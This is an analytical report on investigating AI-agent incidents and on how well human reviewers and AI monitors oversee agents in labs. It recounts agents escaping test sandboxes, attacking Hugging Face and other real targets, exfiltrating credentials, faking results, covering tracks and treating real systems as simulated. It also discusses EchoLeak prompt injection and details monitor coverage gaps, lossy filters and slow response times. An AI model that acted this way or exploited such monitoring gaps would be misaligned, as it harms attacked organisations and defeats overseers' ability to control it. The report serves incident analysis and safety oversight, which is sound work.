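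These conditions don't predict an attack very well. AISI's filters were off and its internet access was on for the whole exercise, yet in 112 of the 122 runs the agents did nothing unsanctioned. "Some route to the internet" also covers three different failures that need different remedies: OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, Anthropic's partner left a path open, and AISI provided access deliberately.

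### Whether an agent can commit an unsafe act

The upper two levels of HFACS, unsafe supervision and organisational influences, apply fairly easily to an AI lab because people supervise and organise the work. AISI's outdated judgement of risk is an organisational influence, and OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July would probably count as unsafe supervision. The lower two levels, unsafe acts and their preconditions, are harder to apply because they describe whoever did the damage.

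Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, built a framework on the same principle as HFACS but with categories meant for agents. They sort causes into three classes:

- **System factors** stay the same from one job to the next. They include training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools.
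- **Contextual factors** come with the particular job, such as an unclear task, access to more tools than the agent needs, or a web page with hidden malicious instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did.

Cognitive errors take the place of unsafe acts, and the other two classes serve as preconditions. Ezell and his colleagues define a cognitive error as an observable flaw in an agent's output or behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. By this definition, an agent can make an error. For example, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but almost never questioned whether it was allowed to attack.

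The other kind of unsafe act in HFACS, the deliberate violation, is harder to apply to AI because it seems to require someone who knows the rule and breaks it anyway. Anthropic changed its mind on this point. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had written in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. An HFACS analyst would have classified that as an error based on a false belief.

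In September, Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis. Its researchers had restarted the models from points partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

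Experiments like these let investigators define errors and violations without settling what goes on inside an agent. An act is an error if correcting a false belief stops it, and investigators can treat it as a violation if the agent continues anyway. By this standard, the attack by Opus 4.7 was mostly an error, while the one by Mythos 5 was closer to a violation. The distinction matters because a clearer prompt should prevent most errors but would do much less to prevent violations.

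A precondition can be defined similarly, as a circumstance whose removal makes the act rarer. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to go out of bounds, but agents also misbehaved in runs with the right instructions. To learn how much the faulty prompt contributed, AISI would have to rerun the exercise many times with and without it, which air accident investigators can't do with a pilot and a flight.

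Reruns also help investigators avoid concluding too much from one record. In July, Anthropic found it encouraging that its internal research model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real. When researchers restarted the model from points in the same run, it usually kept attacking, so the original outcome may have been luck.

But a rerun is itself a simulation. In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case. They might behave better with real victims, or they might conclude that a real environment was simulated too. Anthropic is cautious about predicting which.

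Ezell and colleagues' framework has no class for supervisors or management, which is a bigger gap for anyone investigating a lab. A manager's decision appears only through its technical results, such as a careless instruction or a badly chosen reward. At OpenAI, the most important failure was that a warning didn't reach the people leading the response, and it fits none of the three classes. An investigator could use these classes for the agent and the upper levels of HFACS for the people.

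### The records an investigation needs

Ezell and colleagues list the records an investigator would need to tell one cause from another. Activity logs should contain the prompts, everything the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and timestamps. System documentation should identify the exact model version and what had changed since the previous version. Tool records should cover what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, and any errors it returned. To rerun an incident, the investigator also needs the model itself and its settings.

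Ezell and his colleagues show why this matters with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers discovered in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. Ezell's team couldn't tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to identify the instructions as malicious or had identified them and followed them anyway. Microsoft would fix the first problem by filtering emails better and the second by changing how the model responds to commands in emails.

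Investigators can use logs only if they have been kept. When Ezell and colleagues were writing, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If it had applied the same rule to its own tests, nobody could have found the January incident in August. The agent's written reasoning isn't fully reliable. Anthropic tested new monitors for sabotage and reckless behaviour and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as unreal. A human investigator who relied on the same text could make the same mistake, as Anthropic arguably did in July.

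The list does not include records of what people did. For the third step of a CAST analysis, an investigator would want the duty rota, the messages between teams and a record of who saw each alert.

### One hundred incidents from a public database

*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon, shows what investigators can learn from public records. Walsh and Schulker chose 100 incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused tangible harm from the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI. They found 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards. Injury and property damage were the most common losses, mainly from AI that moves, such as vehicles that came too close to something. Losses of freedom, income or benefits came mostly from software that advises courts, employers and social services.

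They concluded that the losses and hazards weren't specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions behind them might be. This describes their sample fairly, but the conclusion depends on how they selected the cases. A filter for tangible harm would exclude the notes that OpenAI's agents exchanged in May, which hurt nobody but were the earliest sign of trouble.

Walsh and Schulker then carried out a full CAST of one incident, in which a health system used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. Its engineers had trained it to predict patients' future costs as a stand-in for medical need. It automatically enrolled anyone above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. Some groups use less medical care than others who are equally ill, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A later study found that the Black patients in the programme were considerably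 sicker than white patients with the same score.

The CAST also covered the people around the algorithm. The engineers knew little about the medical and social context, the administrators approved a model whose workings they couldn't inspect, and the doctors trusted it. None of them got feedback on how well it worked in use. Walsh and Schulker recommended predicting something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and publishing anonymised results. They also suggested that the model could advise doctors or audit their decisions instead of enrolling patients itself, but warned that this would work only if the doctors didn't share its bias.

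This demonstrates well that CAST can be useful for AI, but the explanations of why people acted as they did are only a few words long. Investigators normally get those explanations from interviews. The incident was also unusually easy to study, since researchers could compare the scores with patients' actual health.

Most database entries offer far less. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which lack logs, system details and information about tools. The OECD's entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is a short computer-generated summary. It attributes the incident to misconfigured test environments, which was Anthropic's explanation in July but is no longer its full explanation. Anyone counting causes from such entries would classify the incident as a configuration error.

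Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that these databases lack support from industry and government, unlike an American database of dam failures, which draws on federal programmes, engineers and professional bodies.

### What labs let investigators see

Investigators at a lab can get much better evidence, but the lab sets the terms. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which had planned for two and then invited them back twice so it could answer questions and provide more data. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, along with the messages from the main board. Agents had altered some of the transcripts, so the investigators couldn't assume every record was accurate. There was also far too much to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often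 unreliable.

OpenAI limited the scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the weeks in May when agents began to exchange notes, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation. The company could also redact anything that wasn't public, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this concern affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

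METR wants investigations to go much deeper. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping a sandbox, faking results or covering their tracks. The count comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Nobody has published the total number of jobs the agents did, so the count can't be turned into a rate, and a company that searches harder will find more incidents. Still, the count makes it hard to dismiss the July accident as a freak event.

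METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it in depth. The researchers would need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. The most thorough investigations would also include retraining a model without parts of its data to see whether the behaviour went away. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

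Anthropic has agreed to something closer to this for its own incidents. METR gets at least eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for staff to share confidential information. The arrangement was useful even before the investigation started, because Anthropic found the January incident while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring about incidents of that kind, but Claude could miss a transcript in which another instance of Claude argues convincingly that nothing is real.

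Giving reviewers more access doesn't always mean the public learns more. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on a report that Anthropic had written about itself. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what the reviewers had found most informative, so readers got METR's conclusions but couldn't check them.

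The labs have several reasons for these limits. Anthropic said that it made its redactions to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. OpenAI limited quotations to protect its intellectual property. Anthropic also withheld most transcripts of its incidents to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked, which is reasonable, but it published the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package. Ezell and colleagues mention privacy law and uncertainty about legal liability as further obstacles.

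Critics of these arrangements point to air accidents, where the company that flew the aircraft doesn't decide what investigators may see. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. Wei and Heim explain that it has no power to regulate, is insulated from politics, and lets outside experts and the companies involved take part. Companies gain access to information about the accident, which gives them a reason to cooperate. For problems that cause no accident, the Federal Aviation Administration handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can promise anonymity. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems work both for learning from mistakes and for punishing them, because people who fear a fine don't report them.

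The comparison is limited because a crash is hard to hide, whereas Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that no independent institution would have discovered the AI labs' incidents if the companies had kept silent. They are right about Anthropic, whose victims hadn't noticed anything, but less so about OpenAI, because Hugging Face detected and announced that attack itself.

Secrecy is also a more serious issue in AI than in aviation. A rival manufacturer would learn very little about building aircraft from a cockpit recording, but a competitor could use a lab's transcripts and training data to build a better model. This is a good reason to keep some evidence confidential, but not to let the lab choose the dates, the questions and the redactions. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence could protect trade secrets and still decide what the public needs to know.

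A government investigator wouldn't necessarily be neutral either. AISI is a public body with considerable expertise, but one of the incidents happened there. It plans to have METR review that incident, so a single nonprofit would be examining the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, each time by invitation.

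## Experiments on people who supervise automated work

When an accident investigation shows that people missed a warning once, experiments can show how often people miss things and what makes this more likely. This matters because people are still the main check on most agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

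### Bainbridge's ironies

Long before AI agents, Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that operators in process plants and cockpits were poorly suited to supervising machines. Designers automate what they can because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. That usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and people are bad at both.

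Taking over an automated process requires skill, which fades without practice, and knowledge of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that knowledge. Someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have it, and probably needs more skill than usual because the process is already going wrong.

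Bainbridge cites studies of vigilance (sustained attention to something that rarely changes), which found that even highly motivated people can't keep it up for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge calls supervision "an impossible task" when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information. The supervisor can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

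Some of these findings apply to AI labs better than others. The half-hour limit fits an engineer watching a dashboard better than someone reviewing code, who always has something new to read. Code reviewers also usually have more time to think than pilots do, because a lab can leave a code change unmerged but nobody can pause an aircraft. The point about skill seems to apply fully. In a 2026 study of coding agents by Dissanayake and colleagues, one interviewee said that their programming was getting rusty because they generated everything with AI.

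In a control structure diagram, an arrow points down from the on-call engineer to the training run. An analyst should ask when that engineer last did a training run by hand, and how long they would take to find out what the current run is doing. The time they take to find out is part of the intervention latency, even if the stop command itself takes a second.

### Simulated cockpits and clinics

Later experiments measured these problems. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues had 24 non-pilots do flight tasks by hand in a simulator while a program monitored the engines. Participants noticed 33% of the program's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when its reliability varied. Automation seems to be harder to supervise when its reliability is constant.

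In 1999, Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested 80 students on another simulated flight task. All of them had accurate instruments, but some also had a computer aid that pointed out events. When the aid missed an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. Researchers call this automation bias, the habit of letting a machine's advice replace one's own checking. It also affects clinicians. A 2012 systematic review focused on healthcare found that wrong advice from decision software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

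Researchers describe people who have lost track of what an automated process is doing as "out of the loop". In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at understanding the situation and at coping when the automation failed.

Many of the participants in this research were students, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiments in an AI lab. If the results carry over, reviewers will check an agent less carefully when it has a good record. At a National Academies workshop, recorded in *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), David Bates of Harvard raised the same concern, that people will oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. An analyst who includes "human review" in a diagram should therefore also record how often the reviewer encounters a real fault. A reviewer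 who encounters one only once a year probably has a process model in which the agent is right.

### Faults in AI-written code

The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) was closer to the work of an AI lab. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that passed the automatic checks. In two others, the checks failed and a comment explained why. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that passed them (39%).

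In 79% of the cases where people missed a fault, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high when they were wrong as when they were right, so a lab would learn little by asking reviewers how sure they are. Asking how thoroughly they had checked was more informative, but only when the researchers compared each answer with that person's usual answer. Activity was also a poor guide, since people who caught the fault spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

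Participants with more programming skill fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success also varied widely by fault, from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

Experienced professionals can also miss security flaws. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), none of 44 professional developers produced fully secure code, with or without an AI assistant, although they knew that the researchers would assess security. The study tested writing code, not reviewing it, but many of the developers didn't recognise that their finished code was insecure. A reviewer with the same gap in knowledge would presumably approve it.

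All these people would have the same control structure, in which the agent submits code and a person reviews it and can send it back. An STPA analyst can record that the reviewer might approve a faulty change, and why. But STPA doesn't require the analyst to ask how often this happens, and the control structure diagram would look the same whether it happened in one case out of twenty or in most of them.

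### Time and volume

Under the capacity formula, a lab with too few reviewers has to give each change less time. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Spending longer may have helped people catch the fault, but some of the difference arose because those who caught it also spent time repairing it. Separating the two effects would require assigning time limits at random.

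*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test of this kind on an AI reviewer checking financial figures in AI-written drafts. The reviewer caught a third of the planted errors when it could look up one figure, and all the errors when it could look up nine. Each extra lookup helped less than the one before. Human reviewers get tired and bored, so their results could be quite different.

Evidence on the volume of approval requests comes mostly from reports and interviews. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. The reports cover only cases where something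 went wrong, so they don't show how often approval works. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry.

Some evidence points against carelessness. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzed 278,790 code review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. These reviewers evidently weren't approving everything without scrutiny, though the extra rounds might only mean that the code was worse.

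To analyse a control structure, it helps to know how many requests each person approves and refuses in a day. If engineers approve 1,000 requests and refuse none, either the agent is very good or the approval step controls nothing, and the analyst can't tell which from the count alone. The analyst also needs to know what the approver sees, because a person who sees only "run the setup script" is authorising whatever the script contains.

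A lab may try to reduce reviewers' caseload by having a monitor clear the easy cases. An example given at the National Academies workshop was a call centre that automated its simple calls, which left staff with only difficult ones and made them more stressed and anxious. This is only an anecdote, but it fits Bainbridge's argument and suggests that reviewers may get through fewer cases in a day when all of them are hard.

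### The AI's own account of its work

Agents usually describe what they did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether these descriptions help people check the work. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three of those participants noticed.

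The second study compared three ways to summarise an agent's finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a cited summary that linked an explanation to screenshots, and a requirements list that showed what a correct answer needed and what the agent had assumed.

| Summary | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements when the agent was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
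| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements list | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart mostly showed the agent's plan, and a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly. But each summary came with different questions, so easier questions may explain some of the gap.

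In the third study, the researchers tested a new display based on what they had learned. People found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display (0.85). All three figures are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants, but a lab that judged the display by speed and user confidence would have considered it a success.

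Other experiments, on different tasks, also suggest that explanations can do harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, largely when the predictions were wrong, and didn't improve accuracy. An explanation may have this effect just by being present, since most participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) didn't read every explanation in detail. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the option of asking an AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, even in a version with 310 participants where all the advice was wrong.

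An analyst can check which of the reviewer's sources of information come from the agent itself, and whether the reviewer has a practical way to say "I can't tell". If the only options are "approve" and "reject", an unsure reviewer with more work waiting will probably approve.

### Reviews of research

Errors in research are often harder to find than errors in code, because an experiment can run correctly and still not support its conclusion. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that produced 166 machine-learning papers without human authors. Fifty-five experts with access to the code, logs and raw results wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. They reported integrity problems, such as invented citations or results that nobody could verify, in 16.7% of the reviews.

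The researchers hadn't planted any faults, so nobody knows how many problems the experts missed. Although 95 papers had at least two reviewers, at most eight had more than one who reported a problem, since the 47 reviews that reported one covered 39 papers. One reviewer probably often saw a problem that another missed or didn't consider serious.

Reviewers may not use the evidence they have access to, so an arrow from logs to a reviewer in a diagram of the pipeline shows only that the reviewer could read the logs. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of published papers. One said that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code, where the AI had found a fault that might invalidate a paper's main data.

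Human review did better in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), an experiment in which AI agents carried out social science studies on four datasets. In one version, agents did everything. In the other, fixed programs handled the data and statistics, and a person had to choose the research question, approve the method and decide whether to publish. Three experts, who didn't know which version had produced each study, found critical failures in 72% of the fully automated studies and 16% of the others.

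Fixed programs account for some of the improvement, so Zhu and colleagues ran 80 more studies to separate their effect from that of the human decisions. With fixed programs, removing the human decisions raised the failure rate from 20% to 35%. Without fixed programs, it raised the rate from 45% to 70%. Overall, there were 13 failures in the 40 studies with human decisions and 21 in the 40 without them. The difference falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% threshold.

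The scoring also overstates how well the human reviewers did. A study that a reviewer refused to publish counted as a success, so someone who refused everything would have had a perfect score. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid publishing bad research, but a lab also needs to know how much good work its reviewers block.

The design suggests why review might work better here than elsewhere. The reviewer made three decisions per study instead of hundreds, and had to approve the method before seeing the final estimates. Some of the evidence came from programs that the agents didn't write. In one study of a health insurance scheme, a fixed test showed that the groups being compared had been diverging before the scheme began. The AI reviewers understated this at first, but the human reviewer refused to approve publication. Zhu and colleagues didn't record how long reviewers spent or what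 they looked at, so it is unclear which of these features matters most. An analyst can still include all these features in a control structure, and none requires reviewers to be unusually vigilant.

### Sampling and planted faults

Labs that can't review every change properly may review a sample. In the invented lab, reviewers could handle 180 of 400 changes a day, so they would have a 45% chance of reviewing a single harmful change. If they catch 39% of the faults they review, as in the coding experiment, their chance of catching that change is 18%. With five linked harmful changes, they have a 95% chance of reviewing at least one and about a 62% chance of catching at least one. Sampling frees up time for careful reading, but a lab needs to know its own catch rate to work out how likely a sample is to catch harmful changes.

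Planting known faults is the obvious way to measure how often reviewers catch faults. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted faults, their true rate for such faults is probably between about 28% and 54%, which is a rough but useful estimate. The lab must also make sure that it removes every planted fault before the code goes into use.

Planted faults might also keep reviewers alert, but the evidence is thin. In the coding experiment, people caught 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent fault. If that small result holds up, planting a fault once a month would barely improve attention. People also improved from 28% to 51% between the first and second rounds, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Every participant got this feedback, so its effect can't be separated from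 that of practice. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators attentive, because they will stop trusting it. A lab could avoid that by telling reviewers in general terms that it plants faults, without saying when.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that tests with planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant. Omissions are probably harder to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI reviewer caught were all omissions. Human experts may have a similar weakness. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos and caught 51% of planted errors where the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of planted omissions.

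Test cases already exist for machine-learning research. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took 1,858 experiment designs from published papers and made a version of each with one planted flaw, such as an unfair comparison. They used these to test AI models. People in the study checked only whether the flaws were real, and an estimated 86% were. Nobody has measured how many of the flaws people would find unaided. The models did better when they were told that one of two designs was flawed than when they had to judge a single design. If people are similar, a lab that announces its tests will overestimate how well its reviewers find flaws in routine work.

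### Rotation and hidden explanations

Attention to a quiet display fades after half an hour, but by Bainbridge's figures operators need 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process. If a lab changed its watchers every half hour to keep them alert, people would leave just as they had begun to understand what they were watching. Bainbridge instead suggested automatic alarms for rare events and a short period of hands-on control in each shift to preserve skill. A lab could copy the hands-on period by having reviewers write some code without agents. None of the recent experiments on AI-made work tested rotating staff or alternating between supervision and hands-on work, so the case for either rests on studies of other jobs.

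The remaining proposal is to hide the agent's explanation until the reviewer has formed a view, which would counter the anchored-reviewer pattern that Carlucci and colleagues derived with FRAM. The flowchart result supports this indirectly. However, some people who used the requirements list felt lost without the agent's steps and went back to the full record more often. Showing the requirements first and the agent's account afterwards might be a good compromise.

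A lab could also hide from reviewers who or what wrote the code, because a label can change their decision even when the code stays the same. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for a security flaw. They then told participants, falsely, that a person had written one of the fixes. Some participants switched to that one, although AI had written both.

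But when Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, the practitioners looked at code for up to 60% longer if it was labelled "AI-generated". Their eye movements didn't suggest that they read it in more detail, and the researchers didn't measure how many faults they found. It is therefore hard to say whether a lab would gain or lose by removing the label.

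*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials in a company's live code reviews, each lasting about a month. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see an AI-written patch, and the slowdown disappeared when the company collapsed the patch out of view. The trials measured review time, not how many faults reviewers caught. A lab could run the same kind of trial to test directly whether seeing an agent's explanation affects how many faults reviewers catch. It would hide the explanation from half of its reviewers and plant enough faults to compare the two halves.

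## Measurements of monitoring and feedback inside AI labs

Human reviewers see only a small part of what agents do in a lab. AI monitors read the work first and flag whatever looks suspicious, so a reviewer's accuracy matters only for the cases they flag. Labs have published a few figures on how much their monitors read, how many cases reach people and how long that takes. Outside reviewers have also checked some of the monitoring.

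### How much the monitors read

In March 2026, OpenAI said it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic. Carlucci and colleagues, who used the figure in their model of a lab, explain that the monitor is a leading reasoning model. It receives the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning, its commands and their results.

The figure may well have been accurate, but OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal coding and didn't run it on the tests behind the July attack on Hugging Face. An automated research pipeline is mostly research workloads, so a lab could monitor nearly all its coding and still miss much of the pipeline. Code review has a similar gap. Carlucci and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that its AI-assisted review mainly matters for infrastructure code, because research code is merged less consistently into the main codebase.

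METR later estimated, across more kinds of work, that monitoring covers roughly 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agentic traffic (Bot Mutiny, *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring*, 2026). *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise that found new weaknesses in the company's monitoring as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes.

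The two figures are compatible, since one is for coding in March and the other is for agents more generally in July. But the monitors miss only 1 session in 1,000 at 99.9% coverage, compared with 60 to 250 in 1,000 at 75% to 94% coverage.

The risk from unread sessions depends on which sessions the monitor misses. If a monitor read a random 75% of sessions, it would have a 99.9% chance of reading at least one session of a harmful project spread over five. But if it skips a whole category of work, such as tests, a project in that category could run for weeks without the monitor reading any of it. An analyst therefore needs a list of the agents that each monitor doesn't read, which can't be worked out from a coverage percentage.

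Both companies have since extended their monitoring. OpenAI aims to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company now monitors "most other forms" of internal agent use, in addition to its high-risk tests and training. The agent use that remains unmonitored could still matter. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, discusses a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

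### How many cases reach a person

OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations over five months, or roughly seven a day. At Anthropic, a first monitor reads a sample of the agents' work, and a second program filters and summarises what the first one flags. Anthropic staff reviewed about thirty summaries a week, according to Carlucci and colleagues, who cite the company's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update*.

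The two figures count different things, so they do not show that OpenAI's staff monitor more closely. An escalation is a case that already seemed serious enough to pass on, while people read summaries to find such cases. Neither figure comes with the number of sessions it was drawn from, so neither shows how often agents misbehave.

The thirty summaries suggest that reading time wasn't the main limit, since reviewing them for an hour each would take less than one full-time job. The larger risk is that the programs discard something important before anyone sees it.

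A hypothetical example shows why a lab needs filters even though they miss some real cases. Suppose a monitor reads a million sessions a month, ten of which contain serious misbehaviour. It flags nine of the ten, along with one in every thousand harmless sessions, or about 1,000 false alarms. Reviewers who can read thirty flagged sessions a week will get through about 130 a month. If they choose at random, they will see about one of the nine real cases on average. A second filter that removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but also loses one real case would leave about 108 flagged sessions, so reviewers could read them all and see eight real cases.

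The second filter is a large improvement only because it loses so few real cases. If it had lost seven of the nine, people would still have a manageable queue and could not tell from their workload that cases were missing. They could not tell from the published counts either, because those measure what came out of the filters. Carlucci and colleagues also quote Anthropic acknowledging that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models. A lab could test the whole chain by planting records of known misbehaviour at the start and counting how many lead to the right response.

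### Response times

The timing condition requires people or programs to detect a problem, report it, decide what to do and act before the harm is done. The published figures cover only parts of this sequence. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites the most complete example, an OpenAI incident in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that.

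| Case | From the activity to review | From review to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding monitors, March 2026 | About 30 minutes | Not published | More than 30 minutes |
| The incident that Rein cites | Up to 18 minutes | 2.5 hours | Up to 2 hours 48 minutes |
| OpenAI's targets, August 2026 | Detection time, plus 30 minutes to notify staff | 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, plus time to stop | More than an hour |

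About nine-tenths of the incident's duration came after a person had started looking into it. Staff may have had a good reason to let the run continue, such as wanting to study behaviour they had decided was harmless. But if that proportion is typical, a faster monitor would make very little difference.

These times can be tested against the events of 11 July. According to OpenAI's report, an agent finished a file at 03:12 UTC that was designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose their own secrets. It uploaded the file at 04:35, and the servers disclosed the secrets at 04:38. If a monitor had flagged the file as dangerous within 15 minutes and staff had then used all the time that the August targets allow, they would have decided to pause the run at 04:27, leaving 11 minutes to stop it before the disclosure. With the timing of the incident that Rein cites, the run would have ended at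 06:00, almost an hour after the agents had posted the stolen credentials on their message board.

If the monitor had recognised the danger only at the upload, people would have had 3 minutes to respond, which is shorter than any time in the table. An alert when the agents regained internet access, more than three days earlier, would have left plenty of time. A lab therefore gains more from a monitor that recognises early preparation than from responding a few minutes faster to the final step.

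The 30-minute figure from March also depends on when the measurement starts. Carlucci and colleagues note that both companies describe reviewing sessions after they end, and that Anthropic's staff often gave Claude Mythos Preview tasks lasting hours or a day. If an agent does something harmful one hour into an eight-hour session, a review that starts 30 minutes after the session ends comes seven and a half hours after the harmful act. OpenAI doesn't always wait for the session to end, since the monitor in Rein's example flagged a run that was still going.

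Late review can still be useful when people can undo the damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats, a distinction that fits the timing condition well. If an agent merges a bad change into a lab's code, the time to loss may last until the change becomes impractical to remove, but if it sends secrets to an outsider, the time to loss ends when the secrets leave the lab. To prevent irreversible harm, a lab needs controls that block the action beforehand, which the report lists separately from after-the-fact monitoring.

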